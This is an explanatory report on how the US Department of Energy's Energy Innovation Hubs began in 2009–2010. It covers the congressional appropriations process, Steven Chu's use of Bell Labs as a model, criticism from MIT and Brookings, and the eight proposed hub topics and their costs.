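# How the US Energy Innovation Hubs began: the Bell Labs model, resistance in Congress and the move to consortia

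## What were the Energy Innovation Hubs, and how does Congress fund a new laboratory?

The Energy Innovation Hubs were research centres that the US Department of Energy began to open in 2010. Each was to receive about $25 million a year for five years to work on one energy problem, from basic science to engineering. Steven Chu, a physicist and then Secretary of Energy, proposed them in the spring of 2009. He modelled them on Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, whose scientists invented the transistor. Chu asked Congress for $280 million to start eight hubs at once. Congress funded three, giving each $22 million in the first year instead of the $35 million Chu had wanted, and added two more in the 2012 budget. Four of the eight original topics had still received nothing when the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board published its *Task Force Report to Support the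 Evaluation of New Funding Constructs* (2014).

The hubs' design also changed. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *What are the Energy Innovation Hubs?* (2010), officials still hoped that every hub would have a central location housing many of its investigators. Five years later, each hub had between 5 and 19 partner organizations, according to the department's *A Comparison of Research Center Funding Modalities* (2015). The department's structure and the way Congress funds it explain much of the change.

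### A department of separate offices

Congress gave the Department of Energy $27.1 billion for fiscal year 2010, but about three-fifths of it went to defence: nuclear warheads, naval reactors, work against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the cleanup of old weapons sites. These figures come from *Energy and Water Development* (2010), a guide by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. The offices that fund civilian energy research received roughly a third, and some of that went to other purposes, such as grants for insulating homes.

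Much of the research happens in the national laboratories, large government-owned sites such as Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Argonne near Chicago and Lawrence Berkeley in California. Universities and companies run nearly all of them under contract. The laboratories have impressive scientists and unique instruments, but also many critics. *Putting Energy Innovation First* (2014), a paper on restructuring the department, reports complaints ranging from the difficulty and expense of working with the laboratories to their lack of focus on the modern economy. Some critics blame the department, which manages the laboratories.

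The Office of Science funds basic research, which aims at understanding rather than a product. Its six programmes range from high-energy physics to scientific computing, and it is the largest federal funder of the physical sciences. It received $4.9 billion in 2010. It now appears to receive about $8.4 billion, since a September letter from the Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), a group that lobbies for the office, described a request for $10 billion as a $1.6 billion increase.

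Other offices were responsible for applied research. In 2010 the four relevant ones were Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy ($2.2 billion), Nuclear Energy ($787 million), Fossil Energy ($672 million), and Electricity Delivery and Energy Reliability ($172 million), which covered the grid. The department's offices are organized on different principles. According to the EFI Foundation (2023), an energy policy group, some handle a fuel, some a technology, some an end use such as buildings or vehicles, and some a stage of innovation.

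Basic and applied research are kept apart partly for historical reasons. Until fiscal year 2005, Congress funded research on fossil fuels and efficiency through the Interior Department's spending bill, so a different set of legislators oversaw it. The case for public money also differs. Companies say they cannot earn an adequate return on long-term fundamental research, and in 2007 they funded only 16% of basic research in the United States, while the federal government funded 59%. Industry funded 61% of applied research and 83% of development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development Funding*, its guide to the 2010 research budget.

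Basic science therefore had support from both parties. President Obama's 2010 request continued a plan, begun under President George W. Bush, to double the Office of Science's budget over a decade. Applied research was more vulnerable to changes of government. The same request sought 20% more for efficiency and renewables and nothing for oil technology, because the new administration opposed government research on petroleum. Priorities shifted the other way in November 2025, when the department reorganized itself to put oil and nuclear power ahead of renewables and efficiency, as Groom (2025) reported in *Trump energy department reorganizes around fossil, nuclear priorities*.

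Each hub had to combine scientific and applied research, which had separate budgets and, as a result, separate managers. Administrations have disagreed about whether the science and applied offices should also report to separate under secretaries. The Obama administration eventually put them under one under secretary. The first Trump administration split them, the Biden administration joined them again, and the 2025 reorganization moved several applied offices back out (McKenzie 2025, *DOE Creates New Fusion Office as Part of Major Reorganization*).

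### From the President's request to a law

The federal fiscal year begins on 1 October, but work on its budget starts long before. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) describes the usual sequence. The President sends Congress a request, due on the first Monday in February, and each department then submits documents justifying its share. Obama had only just taken office in 2009, so the details of the 2010 request did not come out until May.

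The request has no legal force. The House and the Senate each have an Appropriations Committee with 12 subcommittees, and each subcommittee writes one spending bill. Its members question officials at hearings, collect requests from colleagues, and then amend the chair's draft in a session called a markup. The full committee then holds its own markup and sends the bill to its chamber. In 2009 the House subcommittee for energy held its markup on 25 June, which left Chu's department less than two months to explain a new kind of laboratory. The House passed the bill on 17 July, and the Senate passed its own version on 29 July.

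A spending bill typically sets one lump sum for each account, such as "Science", with a few conditions. The committee explains what it wants an agency to do with the money in a separate text, the committee report. Most of this text is not law, but agencies tend to follow it, partly because the same committee will decide their budget the next year. In its 2009 report, the Senate committee rejected funding for one of Chu's eight hubs in a single sentence: "No funds are provided for the Solar Electricity Energy Innovation Hub" (quoted in AIP's *Uncertain Outlook for DOE's Energy Innovation Hubs*, a 2009 bulletin from the American Institute of Physics).

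Both chambers must then pass identical text. In 2009 a conference committee of members from both chambers negotiated a compromise and reported it on 30 September. The House approved it the next day and the Senate on 15 October. Obama signed it into law on 28 October, four weeks into the fiscal year it covered.

That was prompt by recent standards. Between fiscal years 1977 and 2023, Congress finished all its regular spending bills on time for only four years. The fiscal year 2026 energy bill became law on 23 January 2026, in a package with two other bills, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). For fiscal year 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its energy bill on 12 November, six weeks after that fiscal year began.

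A late budget hurts new projects more than existing ones. When a year starts without a budget, Congress usually passes a continuing resolution, which lets agencies keep spending at about the previous year's rate. Most of these resolutions also prohibit agencies from starting anything new, so a laboratory that exists only in a budget request has to wait while established ones keep operating.

Congress normally votes money a year at a time, so a first appropriation does not secure the later ones. The Department of Energy could therefore offer a hub up to $122 million over five years only "subject to Congressional appropriations".

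### Permission and money

Congress creates a programme, or gives an agency the power to run one, by passing a law called an authorization, which provides no money. The money comes from an appropriation, which Congress normally passes second. Under House Rule XXI, a general spending bill may not contain money for a purpose that no earlier law has authorized. Any member can object to such an item, and if the chair upholds the objection, the item is removed from the bill.

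However, this order of events is only a rule that Congress made for itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Authorization of Appropriations* (2016) explains that the Constitution requires an appropriation before money leaves the Treasury, but neither the Constitution nor any general statute requires a separate authorization first. If nobody objects, or if the House waives the rule, the appropriation becomes law and the agency may spend the money. Saturno and Lynch write that such an appropriation can in effect serve as its own authorization.

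There is also an easier route, because the House usually accepts broad legal authority as sufficient. A department with a standing duty to do a certain kind of research does not need a new law for each new project in that area. This allowed Chu's department to introduce the hubs in its budget request, though no earlier law had mentioned them.

By contrast, Congress authorized ARPA-E, the department's agency for high-risk energy technology, in 2007 but gave it no money until 2009. A Secretary who wants to act quickly therefore needs an appropriation more than an authorization.

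Because Congress had not first authorized the hubs, no statute defined what a hub was, how many there should be or how long they should last. The committees that write authorizations usually handle those questions, but in 2009 the appropriators had to judge the idea as well as its cost during an ordinary budget season. Past funding also gives an unauthorized program little protection, because under House rules, money voted for it one year does not authorize more the next. The rules make an exception for public works already in progress, but it covers tangible things such as buildings and roads, and the House has not extended it to scientific investigations.

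### One bill for dams, warheads and solar cells

The Energy and Water Development bill pays for the Department of Energy, including its nuclear weapons work. It also pays for the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds levees and keeps harbours and rivers open to ships, and the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs dams and irrigation works in the western states. The 2010 bill totalled $33.4 billion.

These items compete because each subcommittee has a spending limit. Congress sets a total for the year, the Appropriations Committees divide it among their subcommittees, and each subcommittee must fund anything new from its own share. Chu's $280 million was only about 1% of the department's request, but it was new, and most of the money in the bill was already committed. The final law gave nuclear weapons activities exactly what the President had requested and gave the Corps $320 million more than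 he had requested.

The Corps has an advantage over a research programme because its locks and levees have known locations and local representatives to defend them. About 85% of its civil works money goes to specific projects, some of them added by Congress. The hubs had no locations yet, since the department meant to choose the hosts by open competition once it had the money. The final bill also set aside $292 million within the efficiency and renewables budget for projects that members of Congress had picked, slightly more than Chu had wanted for all eight hubs.

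In February 2009, Congress passed the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, or Recovery Act, to pull the economy out of recession. It gave the department $38.7 billion on top of that year's regular budget of $34.2 billion. Efficiency and renewables received $16.8 billion of the Recovery Act money, and the Office of Science received $1.6 billion. But this was one-time funding, and a laboratory needs funding every year.

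### The programmes next door

Within the department, Chu's hubs most resembled the three Bioenergy Research Centers, which the department named as a direct model for the hubs. The department set them up in 2007, at about $25 million a year each, to study how to make fuel from tough plant matter such as grasses and wood.

Energy Frontier Research Centers (EFRCs) are smaller than the hubs. The department announced the first 46 in 2009. Most were teams from several institutions, with a dozen or two senior scientists and $2–5 million a year each. They do basic research on obstacles to new energy technology, and the scientists propose the topics themselves.

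ARPA-E, the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy, is modelled on the Pentagon agency DARPA. It has no laboratories. Its programme directors, who serve for three or four years, give short-term grants to projects too risky for industry and stop those that miss their milestones. According to the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, they had cancelled about 15 projects by early 2014.

The table sets the hubs, as the department described them in 2010, beside the other three.

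| Programme | Money | Term | Purpose | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Innovation Hub | $22 million in the first year, then about $25 million a year | 5 years, renewable | One problem chosen by the department, from basic science towards commercial use | A central location under the lead institution |
| Bioenergy Research Center | $25 million a year | 5 years, renewable | Basic science for fuels from plant matter | One centre in a single place, another widely spread |
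| EFRC | $2–5 million a year | 5 years | Basic research on topics that applicants propose | Mostly several institutions, one in the lead |
| ARPA-E project | $0.5–10 million in total | 1–3 years | Early technology too risky for industry | Varies |

Each of the older programmes had a single place in the department. The Bioenergy Research Centers and the EFRCs belonged to separate divisions of the Office of Science, and ARPA-E reported directly to the Secretary. In the 2010 budget request, however, the department spread the eight hubs across the budgets of five offices. They therefore appeared in different parts of the bill, and a committee could approve one and reject another.

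## What did Steven Chu want to copy from Bell Labs?

Steven Chu worked at Bell Laboratories from 1978 to 1987 and shared the 1997 Nobel Prize in Physics for research he did there. Within weeks of becoming Secretary of Energy in 2009, he was telling reporters and congressional committees that his department should learn from Bell Labs. He attributed the lab's success mostly to who managed the scientists, how quickly decisions were made, and which colleagues worked nearby, and he said much less about the telephone monopoly that funded the lab.

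### Nine years in New Jersey

In 1978 the University of California, Berkeley, offered Chu an assistant professorship. He had been a graduate student and postdoctoral researcher there, and the faculty, worried about academic inbreeding, let him work elsewhere before starting. He joined Bell Labs that autumn and never took up the Berkeley post. He was one of about two dozen young scientists Bell Labs hired within two years. They had no obligation to do anything "except the research we loved best", as Chu recalled in *Steven Chu* (1998), a short autobiography for the Nobel Foundation. The laboratories and offices were so cramped that everyone followed everyone else's work. Seminar discussions continued at lunch and on the tennis courts.

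Chu's department head, Peter Eisenberger, told him to spend his first six months in the library and talking to people before choosing a project. When Eisenberger told him a year later not to be content with anything less than "starting a new field", Chu said he would be happy to, but could use a hint about which one.

The freedom had limits. In one of his first experiments, Chu tried to measure the energy levels of positronium, a very short-lived atom made of an electron and its antiparticle. When two years had passed without results, his managers strongly suggested that he give up. He kept going with a colleague, Allen Mills, and they finally detected a signal from about four atoms per laser pulse. In a podcast interview, Energy Impact Center's *Steven Chu* (2021), he said that the work had nothing to do with communications but that Bell Labs was willing to support it.

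In 1983 Chu became head of a research department at Holmdel, another of the company's New Jersey sites. There he got talking to Arthur Ashkin, who dreamed of trapping atoms with light. Management had stopped Ashkin's project four years earlier, when it reached an impasse. Chu realized that he could hold atoms by making them very cold first. He dropped most of his other experiments, and by 1986 his group had cooled atoms with lasers and trapped them. This work won Chu his Nobel Prize. Ashkin won one in 2018 for using light to trap small particles and living cells.

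Both stories partly support Chu's later claims about Bell Labs. In each, a colleague at the same site supplied the problem, and Chu could redirect his own effort without writing a proposal. But expert managers had misjudged both lines of research. The positronium work survived because Chu was stubborn, and the atom-trapping work survived because a newcomer happened to talk to Ashkin. Managers' quick decisions can be wrong, and Bell Labs did well partly because a determined scientist could get round a refusal.

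### The features Chu named

Four weeks after taking office, Chu told reporters that the Department of Energy funded excellent basic research but was poor at turning it into products. Inventions from Bell Labs, by contrast, had "fed the entire semiconductor industry", he said (Raloff, *DOE wants to become more like Bell Labs*). On 5 March 2009 he told senators that there had been a "gulf" between the department's science and its development into something useful. His remedy was to make under secretaries share some of their money and agree on how to spend it (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Proposals on Energy Research and Development*, 2009).

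Bell Labs had no such gulf, because a single organization did everything from quantum physics to the engineering of telephone equipment. Physics Today's *Congress rejects most of Chu’s energy ‘Bell Lab-lets’* (2009) quoted Eric Isaacs, who spent 15 years there before becoming director of Argonne National Laboratory, as saying that it "had the full value chain". Isaacs had a stake in the hubs, since he wanted Argonne to host the one for energy storage.

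Chu's favourite example was the transistor. He told the House science committee on 17 March that most of the relevant work at Bell Labs in the 1920s and 1930s went into making vacuum tubes last longer. A much smaller programme looked for a completely new device based on quantum physics, which led to the transistor. Chu said in the *Statement of Steven Chu* (2009) that the department should become "the modern version of the old Bell Labs in energy research".

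In a lecture at MIT in May, Chu explained how a lab like Bell Labs ran. The people in charge were top researchers, and they decided whether to fund a project by talking to whoever had thought of it. They could say no within an hour and yes "within a day or a week", according to MIT Technology Review's *DOE Energy Hubs on the Brink* (2009). It was also easy to find out what others had already tried. After a couple of conversations, Chu said, "you were likely to be sitting down with a world expert". In June he praised Bell Labs scientists to House appropriators for their "very clear, very timely decisions" to fund or abandon a project, AIP's *Energy Secretary Chu Appears Before House Appropriators* (2009) reported.

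He gave a fuller account in a 2013 interview with his old university, the University of Rochester. At Bell Labs, he said, a scientist took a project idea to a manager, who might not believe it. The two would work through it on the board, and the scientist would have an answer that day or that week, with some right of appeal. At a university, the same scientist would write a proposal and typically wait a year and a half or two years before starting.

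Colleagues at Bell Labs were as demanding as managers. One was famous for standing up at seminars and asking, "What the hell are you doing that kind of crap for?" Chu took this as a request to explain why the work mattered. He called the habit "constructive confrontation", a phrase he borrowed from a friend.

Chu also thought it important to hire people early in their careers. In a talk to staff at a national laboratory in Richland, Washington, in August 2009, he showed a slide of his Bell Labs cohort, none of whom had done much when they arrived. According to Xconomy's *Energy Secretary Steven Chu*, he said two-thirds of them later entered the National Academy of Sciences and five won Nobel Prizes. He contrasted Bell Labs with universities, whose departments he called "stovepipes" because they kept researchers in different fields apart.

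Only some of these features need a shared building. By 2013 Chu was calling ARPA-E, which has no laboratories of its own, the closest thing to Bell Labs that he had seen outside it. ARPA-E's technically expert managers argue with applicants and decide quickly, which they can do from an office in Washington. But the agency cannot put a chemist and an electrical engineer at neighbouring benches. Chu wanted the hubs to have both expert managers on site and researchers working close together.

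Chu may also have wanted the hubs to change the institutions around them. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told MIT Technology Review that Chu had asked for as many as eight hubs to "transform the culture and practices of the lab system".

### Who paid for Bell Labs

AT&T had a near-monopoly on American telephone service. Regulators set its prices high enough to cover its costs, including research, and leave a reasonable profit. Telephone subscribers therefore paid for Bell Labs through their bills, and no competitor could undercut AT&T by doing without research. Few private companies have ever had such secure funding for work that might take 20 years to become useful.

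AT&T also owned Western Electric, which made most of the equipment in the network. The two companies set up Bell Labs as a joint subsidiary in 1925, with about 3,600 employees. A Bell Labs inventor therefore had a factory that could make a new device and a customer that would install it, all under one owner. Running the network also continually raised practical problems for Bell Labs to work on, such as how to stop telephone poles from rotting, which its staff studied in outdoor test plots.

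The arrangement was always vulnerable to political pressure. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications and license its existing patents to other American firms for free. It could not enter the computer business, for example, even though its scientists had invented the transistor.

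The decree is one reason why so much of the benefit from Bell Labs went to other companies. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), by Martin Watzinger and colleagues, found that free access to the patents led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only in industries where AT&T could not shut out rivals, which did not include telecommunications. Bell Labs' contribution to the semiconductor industry, which Chu praised, was therefore a result of antitrust policy as well as good management.

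A second government antitrust case, brought in 1974, ended the monopoly. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984, and Bell Labs lost its guaranteed income. Chu stayed for three more years and described life there as "practically perfect in every way", so the effects were not immediate. Dick Slusher, who spent 41 years at Bell Labs, told Physics Today's *The bell tolls for Bell Labs* that for 30 of them the rule was "Do good physics". Then, he said, scientists had to see whether they could help the company, and finally they had to find work that someone outside would pay for. By August 2008, five months before Chu became Secretary, only four scientists remained in the fundamental physics department, according to Laser Focus World's *Staff says Bell Labs has ended basic physics research* (2008).

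Chu argued for using public money because other companies were also retreating. "Is there a Bell Labs in renewables today? Well, no," he told a conference in April 2009, according to Inside Climate News' *Chu*. BP had just announced that it would cut a quarter of its solar workforce, and Shell was closing its solar and wind business. Chu partly blamed the stock market. APS News' *Chu Lays Out Ambitious Plan for Energy Research* reported him saying that August that he had heard "time and time again" of companies that planned four or five years of research and saw analysts punish their shares for it.

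A hub was far smaller than Bell Labs but far larger than a typical university research project. In the late 1960s Bell Labs had about 15,000 employees, some 1,200 of them with doctorates, according to the journalist Jon Gertner's history *The Idea Factory* (2012). By the early 1980s its budget was well over $1 billion a year, more than 40 times a hub's $25 million even without adjusting for inflation. All eight hubs together would have had $200 million a year after their first year. The typical university research project had $150,000 a year, according to MIT Technology Review.

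Comparing a hub with the whole of Bell Labs is a little unfair, because most Bell Labs staff developed equipment and only a small part did research like Chu's. A hub with one problem to solve was more like a few Bell Labs departments. But those departments could draw on the rest of the organization, including specialists in subjects that nobody had thought relevant when a project began. Chu could find a world expert after two conversations because Bell Labs employed so many. A group small enough to run on $25 million a year would have to choose its specialists in advance.

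Nobody would be obliged to use what a hub invented, either. Issues in Science and Technology's *Transforming Energy Innovation*, an essay on how to manage public energy research, points out that new energy technologies have to compete with powerful established ones and fit into existing networks. Prices may not reflect the harm that greenhouse gases do, so they often give new technologies little help. A Bell Labs engineer with a better switch could take it to Western Electric, but the inventor of a better solar cell at a hub would need to find a company willing to build a factory. That company would then need to find buyers.

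### Freedom and urgency

Admirers of Bell Labs praised its managers for letting scientists follow their research for years with no product in mind. Chu said that hub scientists would have similar freedom, according to Physics Today. But his department promised "a fierce sense of urgency to deliver solutions" in a paper issued on 22 July 2009 and quoted in AIP's *Administration Highlights Proposed DOE Energy Innovation Hubs* (2009). Two weeks later, Chu told the President's science advisers, "You've got to deliver the goods." A laboratory run that way seems unlikely to give a young physicist two years to look for light from positronium.

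The department took the urgency from the Second World War. Its paper named the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and "Lincoln Labs at MIT that developed radar" as models alongside Bell Labs. The reference to Lincoln Labs was a mistake, because MIT founded Lincoln Laboratory in 1951, to work on air defence. MIT's wartime radar work took place at its Radiation Laboratory, which opened in 1940 and closed soon after the war. Radar already existed by then, but the Radiation Laboratory developed many of the microwave sets that the Allies used. The Department of Energy repeated the error on its website in August 2010, although it correctly credited the Radiation Laboratory further down the same page.

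The mistake is minor, but the choice of models matters because the wartime laboratories and Bell Labs succeeded in different ways. Scientists at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory, had one device to build and a government that would pay almost anything for it. When the laboratory opened in 1943, physicists in Chicago had already produced a controlled nuclear chain reaction. Enormous difficulties remained, but the scientists knew what they were trying to make. At Bell Labs, the transistor came from a small research programme alongside the main effort on vacuum tubes. It appeared in December 1947, more than a decade after Bell Labs began hiring physicists who knew quantum theory. The department listed the bomb, radar and the transistor as proof that "exceptionally rapid technological breakthroughs are possible", but that description fits the first two better than the transistor.

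Chu drew a similar distinction in the 2021 interview. He said the space race had mostly been applied science and engineering, because "we kind of knew the basic science". In energy, he thought, there was still a lot that nobody knew. If so, energy needed patient research like that at Bell Labs at least as much as an intense effort like the one at Los Alamos.

Chu thought an organization could have a mission without giving every scientist in it a deadline. He told the staff at Richland that Bell Labs had made fundamental discoveries while delivering products to AT&T, and that the national laboratories could do the same. He also thought that the freedom to do basic science helped a mission by attracting better people. He told the President's advisers that funding for basic research at the nuclear weapons laboratories had fallen during the 1990s, and that it had become harder for the laboratories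 to recruit. "The best and the brightest didn't want to be weapons designers," he said, according to Physics Today's *Science key to nuclear labs future says Chu* (2009). He said they wanted to do good science, and that some would become interested in weapons work once they were there.

This describes Bell Labs well, but it was easier to manage there. The mission was better communications, which almost any branch of physics might serve, and it had no end date. One physicist's failed project would hardly matter to the parent company. A hub would have a single problem and five years to show progress, so its director would have to decide much sooner whether an interesting detour was worth the money. The department wanted directors to be able to quickly start new lines of work and drop unpromising ones. Bell Labs management had dropped Ashkin's atom trapping in much the same way.

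### Could anyone build another one?

In 2009, two critics at MIT told MIT Technology Review they doubted that anyone could, or should, repeat Bell Labs. Howard Anderson, a venture capitalist who taught at the Sloan School of Management, said many people had tried to build a small Bell Labs and none had quite succeeded. In Bell Labs' great days, he said, there were not 125 venture capital firms waiting to hire away its best scientists. Now, when investors saw someone on a government salary make a breakthrough, they would offer "$5 million, a chance to be rich", and over time a hub would lose the people it most needed.

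Chu could have replied that scientists wanted more than money. He had told the Senate committee in March that talented people in mid-career were changing fields to work on energy, and that he had not seen such idealism among the young since the 1960s and 1970s. He had himself left Bell Labs in 1987 to teach at Stanford because he wanted students of his own, which gives the argument some support. Bell Labs was never safe from departures either, but it kept producing important work for decades after William Shockley, one of the transistor's three inventors, left in the mid-1950s to start a semiconductor company in California.

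A departure could even count as a success for a hub, since hubs were meant to get technology into use, and a scientist who leaves to start a company takes the technology to market. Still, Anderson was right that hubs differed from Bell Labs, which was large enough to withstand losing Shockley. A hub that depended on a few outstanding leaders would suffer much more if one of them accepted the $5 million.

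William Aulet, who directed the MIT Entrepreneurship Center, thought Bell Labs was the wrong model even if someone could reproduce it. He said industry had moved on to the approach of companies such as the networking equipment maker Cisco, which drew on many outside researchers and readily let technology spread to other firms. He supported bringing groups of researchers together in one place, but thought an open organization would do better than a laboratory that tried to do everything itself. The business scholar Henry Chesbrough had named this approach "open innovation". It rests on the assumption that useful knowledge is spread so widely that even the best laboratory must look for much of it elsewhere.

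Some people in Washington wanted to go further in this direction than Chu. In February 2009, Brookings (2009) proposed a national network of several dozen energy research institutes. Consortia of universities or national laboratories would run the major ones, which would each receive up to $200 million a year in federal money, eight times as much as a hub.

Aulet's objection was easier to meet than Anderson's, because Chu had never proposed a sealed laboratory. In the testimony where he praised Bell Labs, he also promised to build research networks "throughout the nation, and around the globe". The July paper allowed people at other institutions to work with a hub, and Aulet said he found the department's newer emphasis on ties to industry encouraging. Issues in Science and Technology sensibly suggests that universities and start-up companies may be enough where venture capital is active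 and new products are cheap to test, but that a central laboratory on the corporate model may be best in many other cases. But every concession to openness also weakened the case for a single building, because putting researchers under one roof matters less if the most useful expert might work anywhere.

Historians and economists have since provided evidence for both sides. Gertner's book supports Chu on the value of closeness. Mervin Kelly, who ran Bell Labs in the 1950s, believed in putting people from different fields together, and he helped to plan the building at Murray Hill, New Jersey, with corridors so long that its occupants could hardly avoid meeting. However, Gertner also stresses the monopoly's steady income, which let managers plan decades ahead. Bell Labs was also never all in one place. By 1974 it had 22 sites, from New Jersey to Colorado and beyond, so the closeness that Chu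 remembered was within particular buildings, not across the whole organization.

Since American companies gave up this kind of research, universities have done more of the science, and start-ups have tried to turn it into products. Ashish Arora and colleagues argue in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (2020) that this does not fully replace the big corporate laboratories, which could combine several disciplines on the scale that a difficult practical problem needed. Their argument supports Chu's diagnosis, but it does not show that a government department can fill the gap.

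At least one institution with a comparably secure income has tried to build a laboratory on the Bell Labs model. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a wealthy private foundation for biomedical research, already supported about 350 scientists at universities when it decided to open its own laboratory. Gerald Rubin, one of the planners, wanted ideas with a 20% chance of success. He told Physics Today, for its article *New Hughes center a biological reflection of the old Bell Labs*, that anyone whose project was 90% certain to work should think of something more adventurous. The institute could take such risks because it was funded by its endowment and did not have to justify each failure to a legislature.

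The Department of Energy had no endowment or telephone subscribers to provide steady funding. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the standard deviation of the yearly change in funding averaged 27% across six fossil energy and efficiency programmes between 1978 and 2009. In a typical year, a programme therefore had about a one-in-three chance of gaining or losing more than a quarter of its budget. Chu hoped to protect the hubs from such swings with five-year awards, but Congress would still have to approve the money every year.

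## What did the 2009 plan propose?

The department released its plan for the hubs in pieces. The budget request of May 2009 listed eight topics and the cost. Chu explained the idea at hearings over the following weeks, and one of his officials presented a chart comparing the hubs with the EFRCs. The fullest account, a nine-page paper, came out on 22 July, five days after the House passed its spending bill. The funding is consistent across these documents, but they differ on where the researchers would work.

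### Eight topics in five offices

Isakowitz's *FY 2010 Budget*, a set of slides for the budget's release, lists each topic with the office that would pay for it. The table's descriptions of the work come from the Department of Energy's *FY 2010 Congressional Budget Request Budget Highlights* (2009).

| Topic | Office that would pay | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Electricity | Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy | New concepts and materials for turning sunlight into electricity |
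| Energy Efficient Building Systems Design | Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy | Materials, designs and systems that together reduce a building's energy use |
| Fuels from Sunlight | Science | Making fuel directly from sunlight, without plants or microbes |
| Batteries and Energy Storage | Science | Advanced ways of storing electrical energy |
| Extreme Materials | Nuclear Energy | How materials behave under long exposure to radiation, heat and corrosion |
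| Modeling and Simulation | Nuclear Energy | Computer models for designing nuclear reactors and fuel cycles |
| Carbon Capture and Storage | Fossil Energy | Cheaper ways to capture carbon dioxide, using less energy |
| Grid Materials, Devices, and Systems | Electricity Delivery and Energy Reliability | "Smart" materials that let the grid adapt to changing conditions |

The topics were of different kinds. Fuels from Sunlight was a goal, and an outsider could tell whether a hub had reached it. The title Modeling and Simulation referred only to a method, and the subject, nuclear power, appeared only in the description.

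Chu picked the topics himself. According to the July paper, as quoted by AIP, he looked for problems that posed "the most critical barriers" to national energy and climate goals and that the usual ways of organizing research had failed to solve. Unlike applicants for an EFRC, scientists competing to run a hub could not propose their own subject.

He could draw on plenty of earlier work. *Basic Energy Sciences*, the Department of Energy's detailed request for the programme that would run the two Science hubs, describes ten workshops held over the previous six years, with more than 1,500 participants. Their subjects included solar energy, electrical storage, advanced nuclear systems and materials in extreme environments. In December 2008 the programme's advisory committee used the workshops to identify three goals that needed scientific breakthroughs: making fuels from sunlight, generating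 electricity without carbon dioxide emissions, and transforming energy efficiency.

The workshops had examined what basic research each field needed. To decide which problems needed their own research centre, the department relied on Chu's judgement. He was well placed to decide, as he had directed Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory until he joined the cabinet, and he told senators that he had shifted his own research to energy and climate a few years earlier. But because the list depended so heavily on his judgement, it could be hard for anyone else to defend.

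The July paper also replaced the "Extreme Materials" hub on the May budget's list with "nuclear fuel management". By then, the Senate Appropriations Committee had declined to fund the Extreme Materials hub. The new name may have described much the same work, since the original hub was meant to help develop new nuclear fuels and forms of waste.

### What the hubs would cost

Each hub would get $25 million a year, plus $10 million in the first year to renovate space and buy equipment and instruments. Its first five years would therefore cost $135 million, and a second five-year term would add $125 million.

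| Period | One hub | Eight hubs |
|---|---|---|
| First year | $35 million | $280 million |
| Each later year | $25 million | $200 million |
| First five years | $135 million | $1.08 billion |
| Ten years, if renewed once | $260 million | $2.08 billion |

In 2009, Congress was voting only on the $280 million. The ten-year figure assumes that every hub would win renewal, which the department said it would not guarantee. Still, the House Appropriations Committee made the same calculation and told its members that the hubs might cost more than $2 billion over a decade.

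Kintisch (2009), in the press report *Congress Dubs Energy Hubs Mostly Duds*, wrote that Chu had wanted $480 million to start the eight hubs, but also put the start-up cost at $35 million each, which comes to $280 million. The budget documents confirm the lower figure. Chu's slides for the budget's release, *New Energy for America’s Economy*, listed eight hubs at $280 million, and the offices' shares add up to the same total. Science, Nuclear Energy, and Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy would each pay $70 million for two hubs, and the other two offices would each pay $35 million for one. The $480 million may have been the cost of the first two years, with $280 million in the first and $200 million in the second.

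The budget's detailed entries show $34 million, not $35 million, for each of the two Science hubs. The difference is probably the share that federal agencies had to set aside for small businesses, which was nearly 3% of their funding for outside research, or about $1 million of each $35 million.

Another inconsistency suggests haste. The Department of Energy's budget summary put Fuels from Sunlight under the materials science part of the Office of Science and the battery hub under the chemistry part, but the detailed request for that office had them the other way round.

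### The rules in the July paper

The paper had a page or two of general description, a paragraph on each hub, a chart of practical arrangements and six pages of questions and answers. National laboratories, universities, companies and nonprofits could all apply to lead a hub. Outside experts would review the proposals in an open competition for each hub.

According to the chart, a hub's investigators would be "centrally located (one building)", and their co-location was a significant aspect of the design. Researchers at other institutions could join as partners.

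But the department would not pay for new buildings. The extra $10 million in the first year could go towards renovating existing space, but not adding to it. This made sense for a five-year programme, because a new laboratory can take several years to plan and build. It also limited the number of institutions that could host a hub. If each researcher cost $250,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, a hub would employ about 100 people. Few institutions have empty laboratories for that many, and those that do are mostly large. The rule therefore probably favoured the national laboratories and the biggest research universities, which were among the institutions whose habits Chu hoped to change.

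A hub's first term would last five years. Department staff and outside reviewers would periodically check its progress and assess any request for renewal. An Oversight Board set up by the Secretary would act on their findings. Hubs that met "very high standards" would receive a second term. A third would be possible only "in extremely rare instances", for exceptional scientific progress.

This was a little more generous than what Chu had told Senate appropriators on 19 May, when he said a hub would need to show exceptional progress to be renewed at all. By July the department required exceptional progress only for a third term, so a good hub could reasonably expect ten years. The change would help with recruitment, since a senior scientist might hesitate to leave a permanent post for a laboratory that could close after five years. It would also make an unproductive hub harder to close.

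Under the paper's proposal, teams could include economists, policy specialists and market analysts as well as scientists and engineers, and each hub needed a plan for managing its patents and other intellectual property. According to the May budget, the hubs' task was to develop a technology until the risk was low enough for industry to take over. The hubs would not have to sell anything themselves.

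The Bioenergy Research Centers came before the hubs, which were modelled on them. The paper reverses this history and says the centers had adopted some organizational features of the hubs.

### "Ideally" under one roof

The July paper was the Department of Energy's firmest statement about location, and the earlier ones were less definite. In May, Chu told the senators that a hub's team would be "ideally working under one roof". The department's detailed request described "multiple teams of researchers", each working in a separate but related area, who could have worked in one laboratory or several.

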